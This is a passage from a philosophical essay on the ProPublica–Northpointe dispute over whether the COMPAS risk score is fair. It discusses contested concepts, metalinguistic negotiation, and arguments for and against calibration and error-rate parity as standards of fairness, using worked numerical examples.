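Gallie's remarks on social justice fit the case better. He thought the popular concept of justice had only two descriptions, one on which people get what they merit and another on which everyone who cooperates gets what a worthwhile life requires. He found both ideas in any morality worthy of the name, and noted that we encourage children at one time to show their own worth and at another to help the family. One person can likewise see the appeal of both standards for COMPAS.

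Väyrynen doubts that essential contestedness reveals anything distinctive about moral concepts. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his second, third and fourth conditions, and Väyrynen offers "painful" as a counterexample. If one day brings hours of mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain, which day is more painful depends on how we weigh duration against intensity. People can reasonably weigh them differently, and new circumstances may call for new weights. Yet he argues that "painful" is not evaluative in meaning, because someone could wrongly deny that pain is bad without misunderstanding the word. "Money" is similar, since economists list three functions of it that can conflict. Both concepts, like fairness, have several dimensions.

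If Väyrynen is right, ranking the parts of fairness differently does not show that people's dispute is distinctively moral or that it can never end. Disputes about weights often end when people agree on a purpose. Doctors who are short of pain relief might prioritize chronic pain because it does more damage to patients' lives. A county and its critics could similarly agree on how large a gap to tolerate in each rate. Väyrynen expects such disputes to be harder to resolve when the stakes are higher, and the stakes are high when a score affects who goes to jail.

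### Arguing about a word by using it

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have developed a detailed account of how people can disagree about the meaning of a word without noticing. Their *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) begins with a famous case from the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose stereotype of native peoples they reject. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise. He applies it to meek and gentle people, while the cannibals apply it to bold people who collect many scalps.

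Hare thought the missionary and the cannibals clearly disagree. But if "good" meant something like "does no murder" to the missionary and "collects many scalps" to the cannibals, both sides could be right, and there would be no disagreement. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good", and that its meaning has to do with the attitude it expresses.

Plunkett and Sundell deny that people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words, because two people can disagree about something neither has literally said. They imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, tasting the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and nothing has settled how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. In effect, Oscar proposes that they count this chili as spicy, and Callie objects. The outcome matters because it affects whether they add more spice.

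Such an exchange is a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute over what a word should mean in which people use the word rather than discuss its meaning. The stakes can be much higher than in the kitchen example. Two people may disagree about whether waterboarding is torture because they use different definitions. One follows the United Nations definition, which counts any severe suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other follows a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. Even if each is right by their own definition, they still have to decide which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

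The COMPAS dispute has the same structure if we imagine a Northpointe statistician who says "COMPAS is fair" and a ProPublica reporter who answers "No, it is not":

1. By "fair", the statistician means that flags are equally reliable for both races. What she says is roughly true.
2. By "fair", the reporter means that error rates are equal. What he says is also true.
3. By using the word as she does, the statistician also recommends judging risk scores by their reliability. The reporter recommends judging them by their error rates.
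4. These recommendations conflict when a county has to decide whether COMPAS is fair enough to use.

Plunkett and Sundell hold that two people disagree only if they accept things, such as beliefs, plans or preferences, that make incompatible demands on them. The statistician and the reporter meet this requirement even though neither has said anything false.

### Evidence for this reading

Plunkett and Sundell treat patterns of use as important evidence of meaning. If two people keep applying a word differently when they both know all the relevant facts, that is some reason to think they mean different things by it. ProPublica and Northpointe kept applying "fair" differently after they exchanged figures in July 2016.

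Their exchange about whether error rates have any practical use also fits this reading. It added nothing to the figures for COMPAS, but people naturally make such remarks when arguing for one standard over another. Flores and colleagues, by contrast, were reporting how specialists already use the word "bias", which does not settle how courts or the public should use it.

But there is also evidence that the two sides meant the same thing by "biased". If ProPublica's reporters had decided that defendants had no grounds for complaint, they would probably have withdrawn the charge of bias, even with the same error rates. So the error rates seem to have been their reason for calling the tool biased, not what they meant by the word.

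An invented case could provide further evidence. Suppose that Black defendants in some county reoffend less often than white defendants, and that a tool has the same error rates for both. The Black defendants it flags will then be less likely to reoffend than the white defendants it flags. If a reporter called this tool fair without hesitation, that would suggest he equated fairness with equal error rates, whereas hesitation would suggest he probably meant something broader.

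Asking the parties whether they were arguing about a word would help less, since Plunkett and Sundell think ordinary speakers have no clear intuitions about such a subtle distinction. This protects their reading from some objections but also makes it harder to confirm. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they say they have rarely tried to establish that a particular dispute is definitely a metalinguistic negotiation. They have usually argued only that the reading is plausible, which is enough to block Hare's inference. The reading is plausible for COMPAS too, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

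### Can a negotiation over a word be about fairness?

Teresa Marques (2017) objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that these negotiations are neither sufficient nor necessary for disagreements about value. She is responding to Sundell's proposal that they explain disputes about taste and beauty, and she only conjectures that her conclusion holds for other kinds of value.

They are not sufficient because people can negotiate over a word for reasons unrelated to the value in question. Marques imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise an exceptional painter. When the painter seduces him, he becomes infatuated and calls her painting beautiful. His reasons for using the word this way have nothing to do with the painting's aesthetic qualities. In the same way, a salesman who doesn't care about fairness might want courts to equate "fair" with "equally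 reliable" only because his product meets that standard.

Marques also argues that two people who have never met can agree on all of a painting's formal features and disagree about whether it is beautiful, even if neither has a view about how people should use the word. She cites experiments by Liao and colleagues suggesting that "beautiful", unlike "tall", does not depend on a standard set by the immediate conversation. Similarly, two readers in different countries could study ProPublica's figures and disagree about whether COMPAS is fair without wanting to change how anyone uses the word "fair".

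Plunkett and Sundell's work suggests an answer to each point. They can agree that a negotiation is not always about the relevant value, because they allow people to choose between concepts on moral, political, practical or scientific grounds. A negotiation over "fair" is then a moral dispute only if the speakers have moral reasons for their proposals. Giving this answer means conceding to Marques that the negotiation alone does not make the dispute moral.

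In 2013, Plunkett and Sundell considered a similar worry about people who never meet. They replied that such people can already have opposed views about which concept should guide how they live and treat others, and that they would negotiate over a word only if they began to talk. This explains how the two readers can disagree, but it means that their disagreement exists before any argument about a word. In the COMPAS case, they disagree about which standard courts should follow.

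### Can people with different criteria contradict each other?

Plunkett and Sundell gave that reply while discussing Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Moral Twin Earth is like Earth except that a different natural property regulates how people use words such as "right". In Plunkett and Sundell's version, "morally right" means roughly "produces the most happiness overall" on Earth and "conforms to Kant's categorical imperative" on Moral Twin Earth. A person from Earth says that lying to make people happy is often morally right, and a person from Moral Twin Earth replies that it never is. If they mean different things by "morally right", both statements can be true. Horgan and Timmons think that the two speakers must mean the same thing by it, because otherwise we could not explain how they genuinely disagree.

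In one hypothetical county, people have always called a risk score fair when its flags are equally reliable for each group, while in another they have called it fair when its error rates are equal across groups. Officials from both counties look at the Broward figures. The official from the first county says that COMPAS is fair, and the official from the second says that it is not.

If "fair" means whatever statistic each county has used, both officials are roughly right and do not contradict each other. If it has a meaning that both counties share, such as "treats defendants as they are entitled to be treated", they contradict each other. They can disagree in either case, because they recommend different standards for courts. Our impression that they disagree is therefore not enough to show that they mean the same thing by "fair".

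ProPublica and Northpointe are more likely than the two officials to have contradicted each other, because they belonged to the same linguistic community and were addressing the same public. *Externalists* about meaning hold that a word's meaning depends partly on its history and on the wider community, so two speakers can mean the same thing by a word even if they apply it differently. Plunkett and Sundell accept that such factors could in principle outweigh the evidence from how each speaker uses the word.

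Plunkett and Sundell's account is compatible with both moral realism and its rivals. It helps relativists explain how people with different standards can disagree, but it also allows for objective answers about which concept to use. They give the example of a biologist and a chef who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. Each may be right by their own definition, but the biologist's is better for a biology class because it matches natural categories more closely. If one concept of fairness is likewise better for criminal courts, either ProPublica or Northpointe could have been wrong about which concept to use, even if both said something true about COMPAS.

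### Why would anyone care about the word?

Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the immediate topic of a dispute from people's reasons for having it. They describe a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Similarly, ProPublica and Northpointe could have been arguing about what "fair" should mean because they disagreed about what courts owe to defendants who will not reoffend. Their dispute about meaning would then express a disagreement about values. Jacobs and Wallach connect meaning and values even more closely, because they think choosing an understanding of fairness already means choosing which values to uphold.

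The two diagnoses would compete if the parties had the same values and differed only about which definition would serve those values best. Suppose both sides wanted to avoid needless detention without increasing crime. Northpointe might think courts would achieve this by requiring equal reliability, while ProPublica might think they should require equal error rates. This would be a dispute about what fairness should mean, but evidence about the effects of each definition could settle it.

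Northpointe's remark about what is useful to criminal justice agencies could fit this description, but ProPublica's answer does not. ProPublica argued that a tool could serve judges well and still be unfair to defendants, not that equal error rates would help agencies achieve their aims.

A hypothetical bargain can show how much the word "fair" mattered to each side. Northpointe could keep calling COMPAS fair, but courts would stop using it until its false positive rates were nearly equal for Black and white defendants. If ProPublica's reporters would accept, they cared about the word mainly because of how courts treat defendants. Northpointe would probably refuse, either because it thought courts were right to use the tool or because it wanted to keep selling it.

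## Can argument show that one side is mistaken?

If argument alone could rule out one of the two standards, the party that relied on it, ProPublica or Northpointe, would be mistaken. Several philosophers have tried to rule one out, most often error-rate parity. They have refuted some strong general claims, such as the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But they have not shown that either party's verdict on COMPAS was a mistake, because each argument depends on a moral premise that the party could reject without getting a fact wrong or contradicting itself. A moral realist will say that rejecting a true moral premise is also a mistake, but showing this takes more than logic and the facts.

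### People, coins and rooms

The best-known argument against error-rate parity is a counterexample by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He describes a prediction method that seems perfectly fair and shows that its error rates are unequal. If the method is fair, then fairness does not require equal error rates.

Each person in the example receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as a score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method does not use the room assignments, and no other method can be expected to do better.

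Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows, with heads in the place of reoffending:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
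| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| FPR | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| FNR | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

Both kinds of error are more common in room B because it has more coins that are hard to predict. The impossibility results do not explain the difference, since the base rates are equal. The scores are still calibrated, because coins with a given label land heads at the stated rate in both rooms.

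Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration. The criteria he rejects include predictive parity, since the positive predictive values for the two groups in his example are 75% and 60%. His argument therefore does not support Northpointe's standard.

One might object that a prediction can't be unfair to anyone if it has no consequences. Hedden replies that we could add some, such as making everyone predicted to get heads pay $10. Of the ten people in each room whose coins land tails, four in room B and three in room A would then pay because of a wrong prediction, but nobody would pay because of their room. He also shows that the argument doesn't need coins. If we used any calibrated method of predicting crime and sorted the defendants into rooms at random, the error rates could differ depending on who ended up where,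 but it would be odd to call the method biased against the people in one room.

### Why people are not coins

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. According to its subtitle, morally distinct types of prediction need different standards of fairness. The label on a coin gives a fact about that coin, whereas a COMPAS score is an estimate based on how other people with similar answers behaved. This difference could matter, because a defendant may resent being judged by what others did, especially if such judgements are wrong more often for people of his race.

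Hedden accepts that his example is unrealistic. Race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression, and it affects both how people behave and what their records contain. He thinks this doesn't matter, because a single counterexample shows that a standard isn't necessary for fairness. He is right about any standard meant to apply to every pair of groups. But ProPublica didn't claim that its standard applies to people sorted into rooms. Its reporters could hold a narrower principle, that a court should not make more mistakes about harmless people in a group the state has long mistreated than about harmless people in other groups. Hedden could answer that the mistreatment is then what makes the errors unfair, but the reporters could agree without changing their verdict on COMPAS.

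Hedden also limits his question to whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group membership, and he doubts that anyone owes fairness to groups as such. Someone who thinks that Black residents of Broward County have a collective complaint can reject this premise. He is mainly concerned with predictions, and says that a court might respond to injustice by using different cutoffs for different groups. One could therefore accept everything he says about the algorithm and still ask judges to use it differently.

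Some defenders of error-rate parity change what counts as an error. Under the usual standard, a court makes a mistake whenever it flags someone who does not go on to reoffend, but under the revised one, it does so only if the person was low-risk at the time. Flagging a man who had a 75% chance of reoffending was not a mistake, even if he did not reoffend. The coin case does not count against this revised standard. The method predicted heads for everyone whose coin was biased towards heads and for nobody else, so its revised error rates are zero in both rooms.

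The revision makes the standard much harder to apply. Nobody can observe a defendant's true risk, so ProPublica can no longer use its figures, which depend on later arrests, to show that COMPAS violated the standard. Anyone who accepts the revision must also accept that fairness depends on what people are really like, not only on the evidence about them. Suppose a man loses his job through discrimination, and his unemployment raises his score even though he is no more likely to reoffend than a man with a job. If this kind of misleading evidence is more common among Black defendants, they have a complaint under the revised standard. Northpointe could reply that a court can only go by the evidence it has. The two sides would then disagree about what the court owes the man, even though they agree about him and his score.

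### Counting people far from the cutoff

Hedden connects his example with *infra-marginality*, a problem that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel introduced into this debate. As he reports their view, a fair tool treats borderline cases alike. The least risky Black defendant it flags should be exactly as risky as the least risky white defendant it flags. But an error rate also counts everyone far from the border, so it depends on how many obvious cases each group contains.

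The Broward figures show how strange the results can be. Suppose the county had arrested another 1,637 Black people who posed no danger, and COMPAS had given them all low scores. The 805 mistaken flags would then be a share of 3,432 Black non-reoffenders instead of 1,795, and the false positive rate would fall to 23.5%, the same as for white defendants. The rate would have fallen because the police arrested more harmless people, with no change in how COMPAS treated the original defendants.

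The example makes it hard to regard the false positive rate as purely a measure of how a tool treats people, though a defender of error-rate parity can reply that pointless arrests are unjust for other reasons and that equal error rates were never supposed to be the only requirement. Predictive parity has a similar weakness, since it depends on how many high-scoring people are arrested. If the county had arrested 500 more Black people who scored 10, and 450 of them had reoffended, the positive predictive value for Black defendants would have risen from 63% to 68%. Calibration is less affected by this problem because it compares people with the same score.

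Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that fairness concerns the threshold a tool applies to each person. ProPublica could say that it also concerns how mistakes add up across a community. Long, who rejects error-rate parity, accepts that the total number of mistakes can matter. If many people in one community go to jail unnecessarily, each further mistake may do more damage there. But he treats this as a reason to give those mistakes more weight when choosing the threshold rather than to equalise the error rates.

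### Would you rather be in the other group?

Long's own argument starts from the fact that a court using a calibrated score can equalize false positive rates only by setting a lower cutoff for the group with the lower base rate. In Broward County, the court would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants it considered equally likely to reoffend. Long thinks a fair cutoff reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be for the people it affects, which doesn't depend on their group's base rate.

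He illustrates the point with a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course, each with 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of her Bs are correct in both sections. But 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B (two of 20), compared with 40% in section 2 (four of ten).

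Filbert, who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. The teacher uses the same marking scheme for everyone, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long adds the premises that if an inequality gives you no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, you have no complaint based on it, and that if nobody in a group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them.

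Long describes the marking as calibrated, but in his numbers only the Bs are equally reliable in both sections. An A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 but only six of ten in section 2. This error doesn't undermine his argument, because the numbers can be corrected. For example, 17 papers in section 2 could deserve a B and 13 an A. If the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrong, and ten As, one of them wrong, both grades are as reliable in section 2 as in section 1, but the false positive rates still differ, at 31% in section 2 and 10% in section 1.

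The argument depends on what Filbert keeps when he imagines changing sections. If he keeps his own paper, he gets the same grade. But if he knows only that his paper deserves an A, and not how the teacher will judge it, he should prefer section 1. With student papers, it is natural to assume he keeps his own, because the section did not influence what he wrote.

It is less natural with race. COMPAS does not use race, so a Black defendant would get the same score if he were white with the same answers and arrests. But if he had grown up white, some of those answers and arrests might have been different. Someone who thinks a court should take a person's record as given will agree with Long. Someone who thinks the record partly reflects how the county treats its Black residents will say he does have a reason to wish he had been in the other group. Whether to hold his record fixed when judging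 the fairness of his score is a moral question, although how far it would have differed is a factual one.

Long also imagines a court that uses the scores to give money to high-risk defendants. To equalise false positive rates, the court would have to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants and so pay fewer of them. Long concludes that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. A critic can reply that fairness requires equal rates only when the scores are used to impose burdens, because nobody is wronged by receiving money they did not need. This reply is consistent, but a critic who makes it has to give up on a single statistical test for every use of a score.

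According to Long, error-rate parity is attractive partly because it resembles a fair lottery. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough to go, but have only 120 places. Each person, man or woman, should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. The same may seem true of defendants who will not reoffend. But a court doesn't know who they are, so Long thinks it makes no sense to ask the court to equalise their chances directly. A critic could reply that a harmless person's claim not to be jailed is just as strong when the court cannot recognise it.

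Long can reject ProPublica's standard without defending COMPAS. He thinks the scores are probably miscalibrated as a measure of crime because of biased policing, and that abolishing pretrial detention would often be fairest.

### Giving each group's mistakes equal weight

According to Hedden, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. If the ratios differ, the tool may be erring toward caution with one group and toward leniency with the other. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants.

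Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness and does not claim that fairness requires equal ones, so the coin case, where the ratios are 3 and 1, does not refute her. It does weaken the evidence by showing that one cutoff, applied to everyone, can produce very different ratios. We have to rule out different mixtures of easy and hard cases, or different base rates, as the explanation before we conclude that COMPAS treats mistakes about Black defendants as less serious.

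In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people in each group relative to the others, not on the outcomes the groups receive. They draw on P. F. Strawson's idea that we feel resentment when others fail to show us goodwill. If they are right, neither unequal error rates nor miscalibration is unfair in itself.

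Both parties could adopt this view without changing their conclusions. Northpointe could say that a court shows equal concern by using one cutoff for everyone. ProPublica could say that a county that knows about the gap in false positive rates and does nothing shows less concern for Black defendants. To decide between them, we would need to know what equal concern requires of someone who cannot avoid mistakes.

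### What does a score of 8 mean?

The usual argument for calibration is that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever a person's race. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that every person belongs to many groups, and that a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others.

She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows what share of each group has the predicted outcome:

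| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race, because the average is 80% for both Black and white people. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20, and has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we classify her by race, 67.5% if we classify her by sex and 70% if we use all three characteristics. The probability we assign to a person depends on how we group them, and we cannot determine from the figures which group to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

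Calibrating the score for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. If a tool makes any errors, we can define a group of the people it was wrong about. Hu adds that a judge who somehow knew the right group for every defendant could look up each person's probability directly, and so would no longer need the assurance calibration was supposed to give.

A defender of calibration could claim only that a score of 8 corresponds to the same average risk among Black and white defendants. Hu thinks this is little comfort to an individual. Her objection is strongest if fairness is owed to individuals. But someone who singles out race because of its history can want scores to be calibrated by race without assuming that race determines anyone's true probability. Hu leaves room for other defences of calibration.

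The objection also applies to ProPublica's standard, because Hu extends it to every inference from group statistics to how an individual was treated. A 50-year-old Black woman who will not reoffend does not have a 45% chance of being flagged just because 45% of Black non-reoffenders were flagged. If the objection succeeds, it removes calibration's supposed advantage over error-rate parity but doesn't show that error-rate parity is better.

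### When miscalibration is harmless

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines it. Under his definition, when nobody acts from hostility or a belief that one group is inferior, a practice is discriminatory only if it makes members of a socially important group worse off than others.

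In their first case, miscalibration is unfair. Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the chance that they will enjoy a film. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike −1 and not watching 0, so each should watch a film if the chance is above 50%. The estimates are accurate for women but not for men, so Bob watches films he should have skipped and skips ones he should have watched, and men are worse off.

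Equal error rates would not solve Bob's problem. Suppose the service recommends the same proportion of unsuitable films to Bob and Ann, but Bob has only a 10% chance of enjoying his and Ann has a 40% chance of enjoying hers. Each bad recommendation then leaves Bob worse off by 0.8 on average and Ann by 0.2.

Their other case is a judge who refuses parole to prisoners labelled high-risk. The labels come from a calibrated score, with different cutoffs for men and women to equalize their error rates. As a result, a high-risk label is less reliable for one sex than for the other. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, which is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to suffer this harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the unequal reliability is not discrimination.

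Northpointe could object that the labels are miscalibrated in this case but the underlying score is still calibrated. Loi and Heitz reply that the labels are what affect the prisoners. The case is therefore a better argument against predictive parity than against calibration of the score.

The conclusion also depends on whom we include in the average, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a note. If COMPAS had had a false positive rate of 23.5% for both races in Broward County, it would have wrongly flagged 11% of *all* Black defendants and 14% of *all* white defendants, because a larger share of the white defendants did not reoffend. White defendants would then be worse off on average. Loi and Heitz suggest that one can justify averaging separately over people who reoffend and people who don't if the two groups deserve different treatment. Northpointe could deny that anyone deserves different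 treatment for a crime they have not yet committed.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues against calibration by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. We do not think an employer is unfairly biased just because its assessments of applicants are not calibrated across groups, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. A defender of calibration could draw the opposite conclusion and demand calibration of employers too. The comparison supports Lippert-Rasmussen only if we trust our judgements about hiring more than those about algorithms.

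### A calibrated score that tells the judge nothing

A tool can also be calibrated and still treat one group very badly. Suppose a court assesses 100 people from Eastside and 100 from Westside. In each district, half have an 80% chance of reoffending and half have a 20% chance. The tool uses all the available information about people from Eastside but only the address of people from Westside, so it gives everyone from Westside the district's average, 0.5. The judge detains everyone with a score of 0.5 or more.

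| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 50 people, 40 reoffend | None |
| Score of 0.5 | None | 100 people, 50 reoffend |
| Score of 0.2 | 50 people, 10 reoffend | None |
| Detained | 50 | 100 |
| FPR | 10 of 50 = 20% | 50 of 50 = 100% |

Every score is calibrated, even in the stricter sense. Yet the judge detains everyone from Westside, including 50 people whom the tool could have identified as low-risk. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results did not require the designer to accept this outcome.

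This example is consistent with the views of Hedden and Long, who argue only that calibration may be necessary for fairness and deny that it is sufficient. Long says that people can complain if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than it needs to, or if someone chose it to disadvantage their group. But the example does show that no one can infer from calibration alone that COMPAS was fair. The false positive rates of 20% and 100% would also be an outsider's first sign of the problem, which is the role Hellman gives to error rates.

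### Are both standards beside the point?

Other writers think ProPublica and Northpointe both chose the wrong standard of fairness. Castro argues in *Just Machines* that error-rate parity and calibration capture only *formal fairness*, the equal and impartial application of rules. In his view, formal fairness is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding wrongful bias against protected groups.

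One of his examples shows how an impartial rule can be unfair. A school district that wants to hire effective teachers finds that its best ones, judged by gains in their pupils' test scores, went to certain colleges, so it decides to interview only graduates of those colleges. But suppose minority teachers tend to work in schools with many minority pupils, and these schools get less money, which makes test scores hard to raise. The colleges that look successful will then have few minority graduates. The district applies the same rule to every applicant, but minority applicants lose out because of how it funds its schools.

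ProPublica and Northpointe could both accept this example, since a tool that meets either standard may still be unfair for another reason. It is harder to show that neither standard is necessary. Castro's description also fits calibration better than error-rate parity. Most people would not say that using a different cutoff for each race is applying a rule impartially, so ProPublica could say it was asking for more than formal fairness.

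*Proceed with Caution* makes a related objection. The formal approaches compare like cases, but in an unjust society they are wrong about which cases are alike. Two defendants with the same number of arrests may not be alike if the police patrol only one of their neighbourhoods. The paper concludes that designers should account for the effects of structural injustice. Someone who thinks legislatures, not designers, should address social injustice could accept every fact about policing and still reject this conclusion.

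Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and says that the debate about whether algorithms can be fair is misdirected. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that we should examine the organisation and politics around it. In Broward County that would mean asking what judges do with the scores and how many people the county keeps in jail, before asking how COMPAS distributes its errors.

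Hedden, who defends calibration, also recommends looking beyond the algorithm. He compares the problem with a charge for driving in a city at busy times, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, rather than abandon the charge or add exemptions. Similarly, it might leave a risk score alone and reform criminal justice or pay reparations. Such reforms may reduce how much depends on the choice of fairness standard, but they do not settle that choice. A defendant who is in jail this week because of a mistaken flag gets little from a later reform, and a judge still has to decide what to do with his score.

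In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher thinks that the main problems with the statistical criteria come from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness rather than as evidence. If he is right, calibration and unequal error rates can both be relevant to whether COMPAS was fair.

Whether argument could correct ProPublica depends on what it was using its figures to show. If it offered the unequal error rates as evidence that COMPAS was using race, the age-only rule of Rudin and colleagues was a strong reply, and ProPublica would have to accept a better explanation of its figures or find new evidence. But if the reporters thought the injustice lay in the mistaken flags themselves, and in who received them, no explanation of how the tool worked would answer them. ProPublica took the side of the wrongly classified defendants in its July reply, which fits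 the second reading better.

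## Is it a clash of values?

ProPublica and Northpointe could have agreed on the facts, understood each other's words, made no mistake that argument can expose, and still reached opposite conclusions because they cared about different things. Their values would explain their different standards of fairness only if they disagreed about whether it matters in itself how a court's mistakes are divided between Black and white defendants. If Northpointe cared more about public safety and ProPublica more about defendants, that would explain why one side might want courts to detain more people than the other did, but not why they chose different standards.

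### How bad is each kind of mistake?

A judge at a bail hearing can make two mistakes. She can detain someone who would not have reoffended, or release someone who then does. Let c be the cost of the first mistake and d the cost of the second. If a defendant's chance of reoffending is r, detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − r) × c, and releasing him has an expected cost of r × d. Detention is the better choice when the second cost is at least as large as the first, which means when:

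r ≥ c/(c + d)

A judge who thinks a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release should detain only people with a risk of 75% or more. The threshold is 50% if she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, and 20% if she thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a more general formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. They point out that detention does harm even when the defendant would have reoffended, so the gain from detaining him is the value of preventing the crime minus the harm of holding him. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold is 50%. The simpler formula gives the same answer if d stands for that net gain.

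People disagree about c and d, but we can't predict from their views on these which standard of fairness they will prefer. A strict judge and a lenient judge can each apply one threshold to everyone, and each will usually produce unequal error rates if the groups differ in risk. In Broward County, raising the cutoff from 5 to 8 greatly reduced the number of mistaken flags but left the false positive rates unequal. A court that wants equal false positive rates can also be strict or lenient, by choosing a low or a high pair of cutoffs.

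How bad a mistake is might also depend on the defendant's group, and Long accepts that different thresholds may then be appropriate. Suppose a court detains Black defendants at a risk of 20% and white defendants at a risk of 10%. By the formula, c is a quarter of d for Black defendants and a ninth of d for white defendants, so the court is treating a wrongful detention as 2.25 times as bad when the defendant is Black. A court could defend this with Long's point about communities that already bear many mistakes, but thresholds chosen for that reason would produce equal false positive rates only by coincidence. Anyone who wants equal rates, whatever thresholds that takes, must have another reason.

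### Who bears the mistakes?

Two hypothetical counties each have 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who will not reoffend. The first wrongly detains 300 of the Black defendants and 100 of the white ones. The second wrongly detains 200 from each group. Crime is the same in both counties, and every wrongful detention does the same harm. Someone who cares only about total harm will have no preference between the two systems, while someone who prefers the second county's system thinks the distribution of mistakes matters in itself.

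We can test how much equality matters to her by increasing the number of people the second county wrongly detains. She might still prefer it if it wrongly detained 220 people of each race, 40 more people overall than the first county. But if it wrongly detained 300 of each, no Black defendant would be better off than in the first county, and 200 more white defendants would be wrongly detained. Few people would choose that for the sake of equality, so most people who care about how mistakes are distributed must also care about how many there are.

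The rival value is that courts should treat equally dangerous people alike, which is one argument for a single threshold. Someone who holds this value will object if a court detains a white defendant and releases a Black defendant with the same risk, even if the policy does not increase crime.

This value has consequences beyond race. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Anyone who defends COMPAS because it treats equally risky people alike should therefore object to using the same cutoff for men and women.

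Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, connect the choice of standard to the deeper moral question of what justifies giving people unequal outcomes. They propose that people who are equal in the feature that justifies unequal outcomes should have the same chances of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other socially important group. Their principle doesn't specify this feature, which might be need, responsibility or desert, depending on one's theory of justice.

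The principle can support either side when applied to bail. If only the crime a person would actually commit can justify detaining him, everyone who would not reoffend is equal in the relevant respect, so their chances of detention should not depend on race, as ProPublica's standard requires. If the risk a person poses, judged on the available evidence, is enough to justify detention, people with the same risk should have the same chances of detention, which a single threshold ensures. Loi and colleagues think both standards seem relevant at first sight, but that fairness may often require neither.

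### What would equal false positive rates cost?

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much public safety Broward County would lose by equalising its false positive rates. They first proved that a single threshold prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions. Roughly, if a court detains someone with a 30% risk and releases someone with a 40% risk, it could swap them and expect less crime without detaining more people. A single threshold leaves no such swaps. Equal false positive rates usually require a different threshold for each race, so the court detains some people while releasing others who are riskier.

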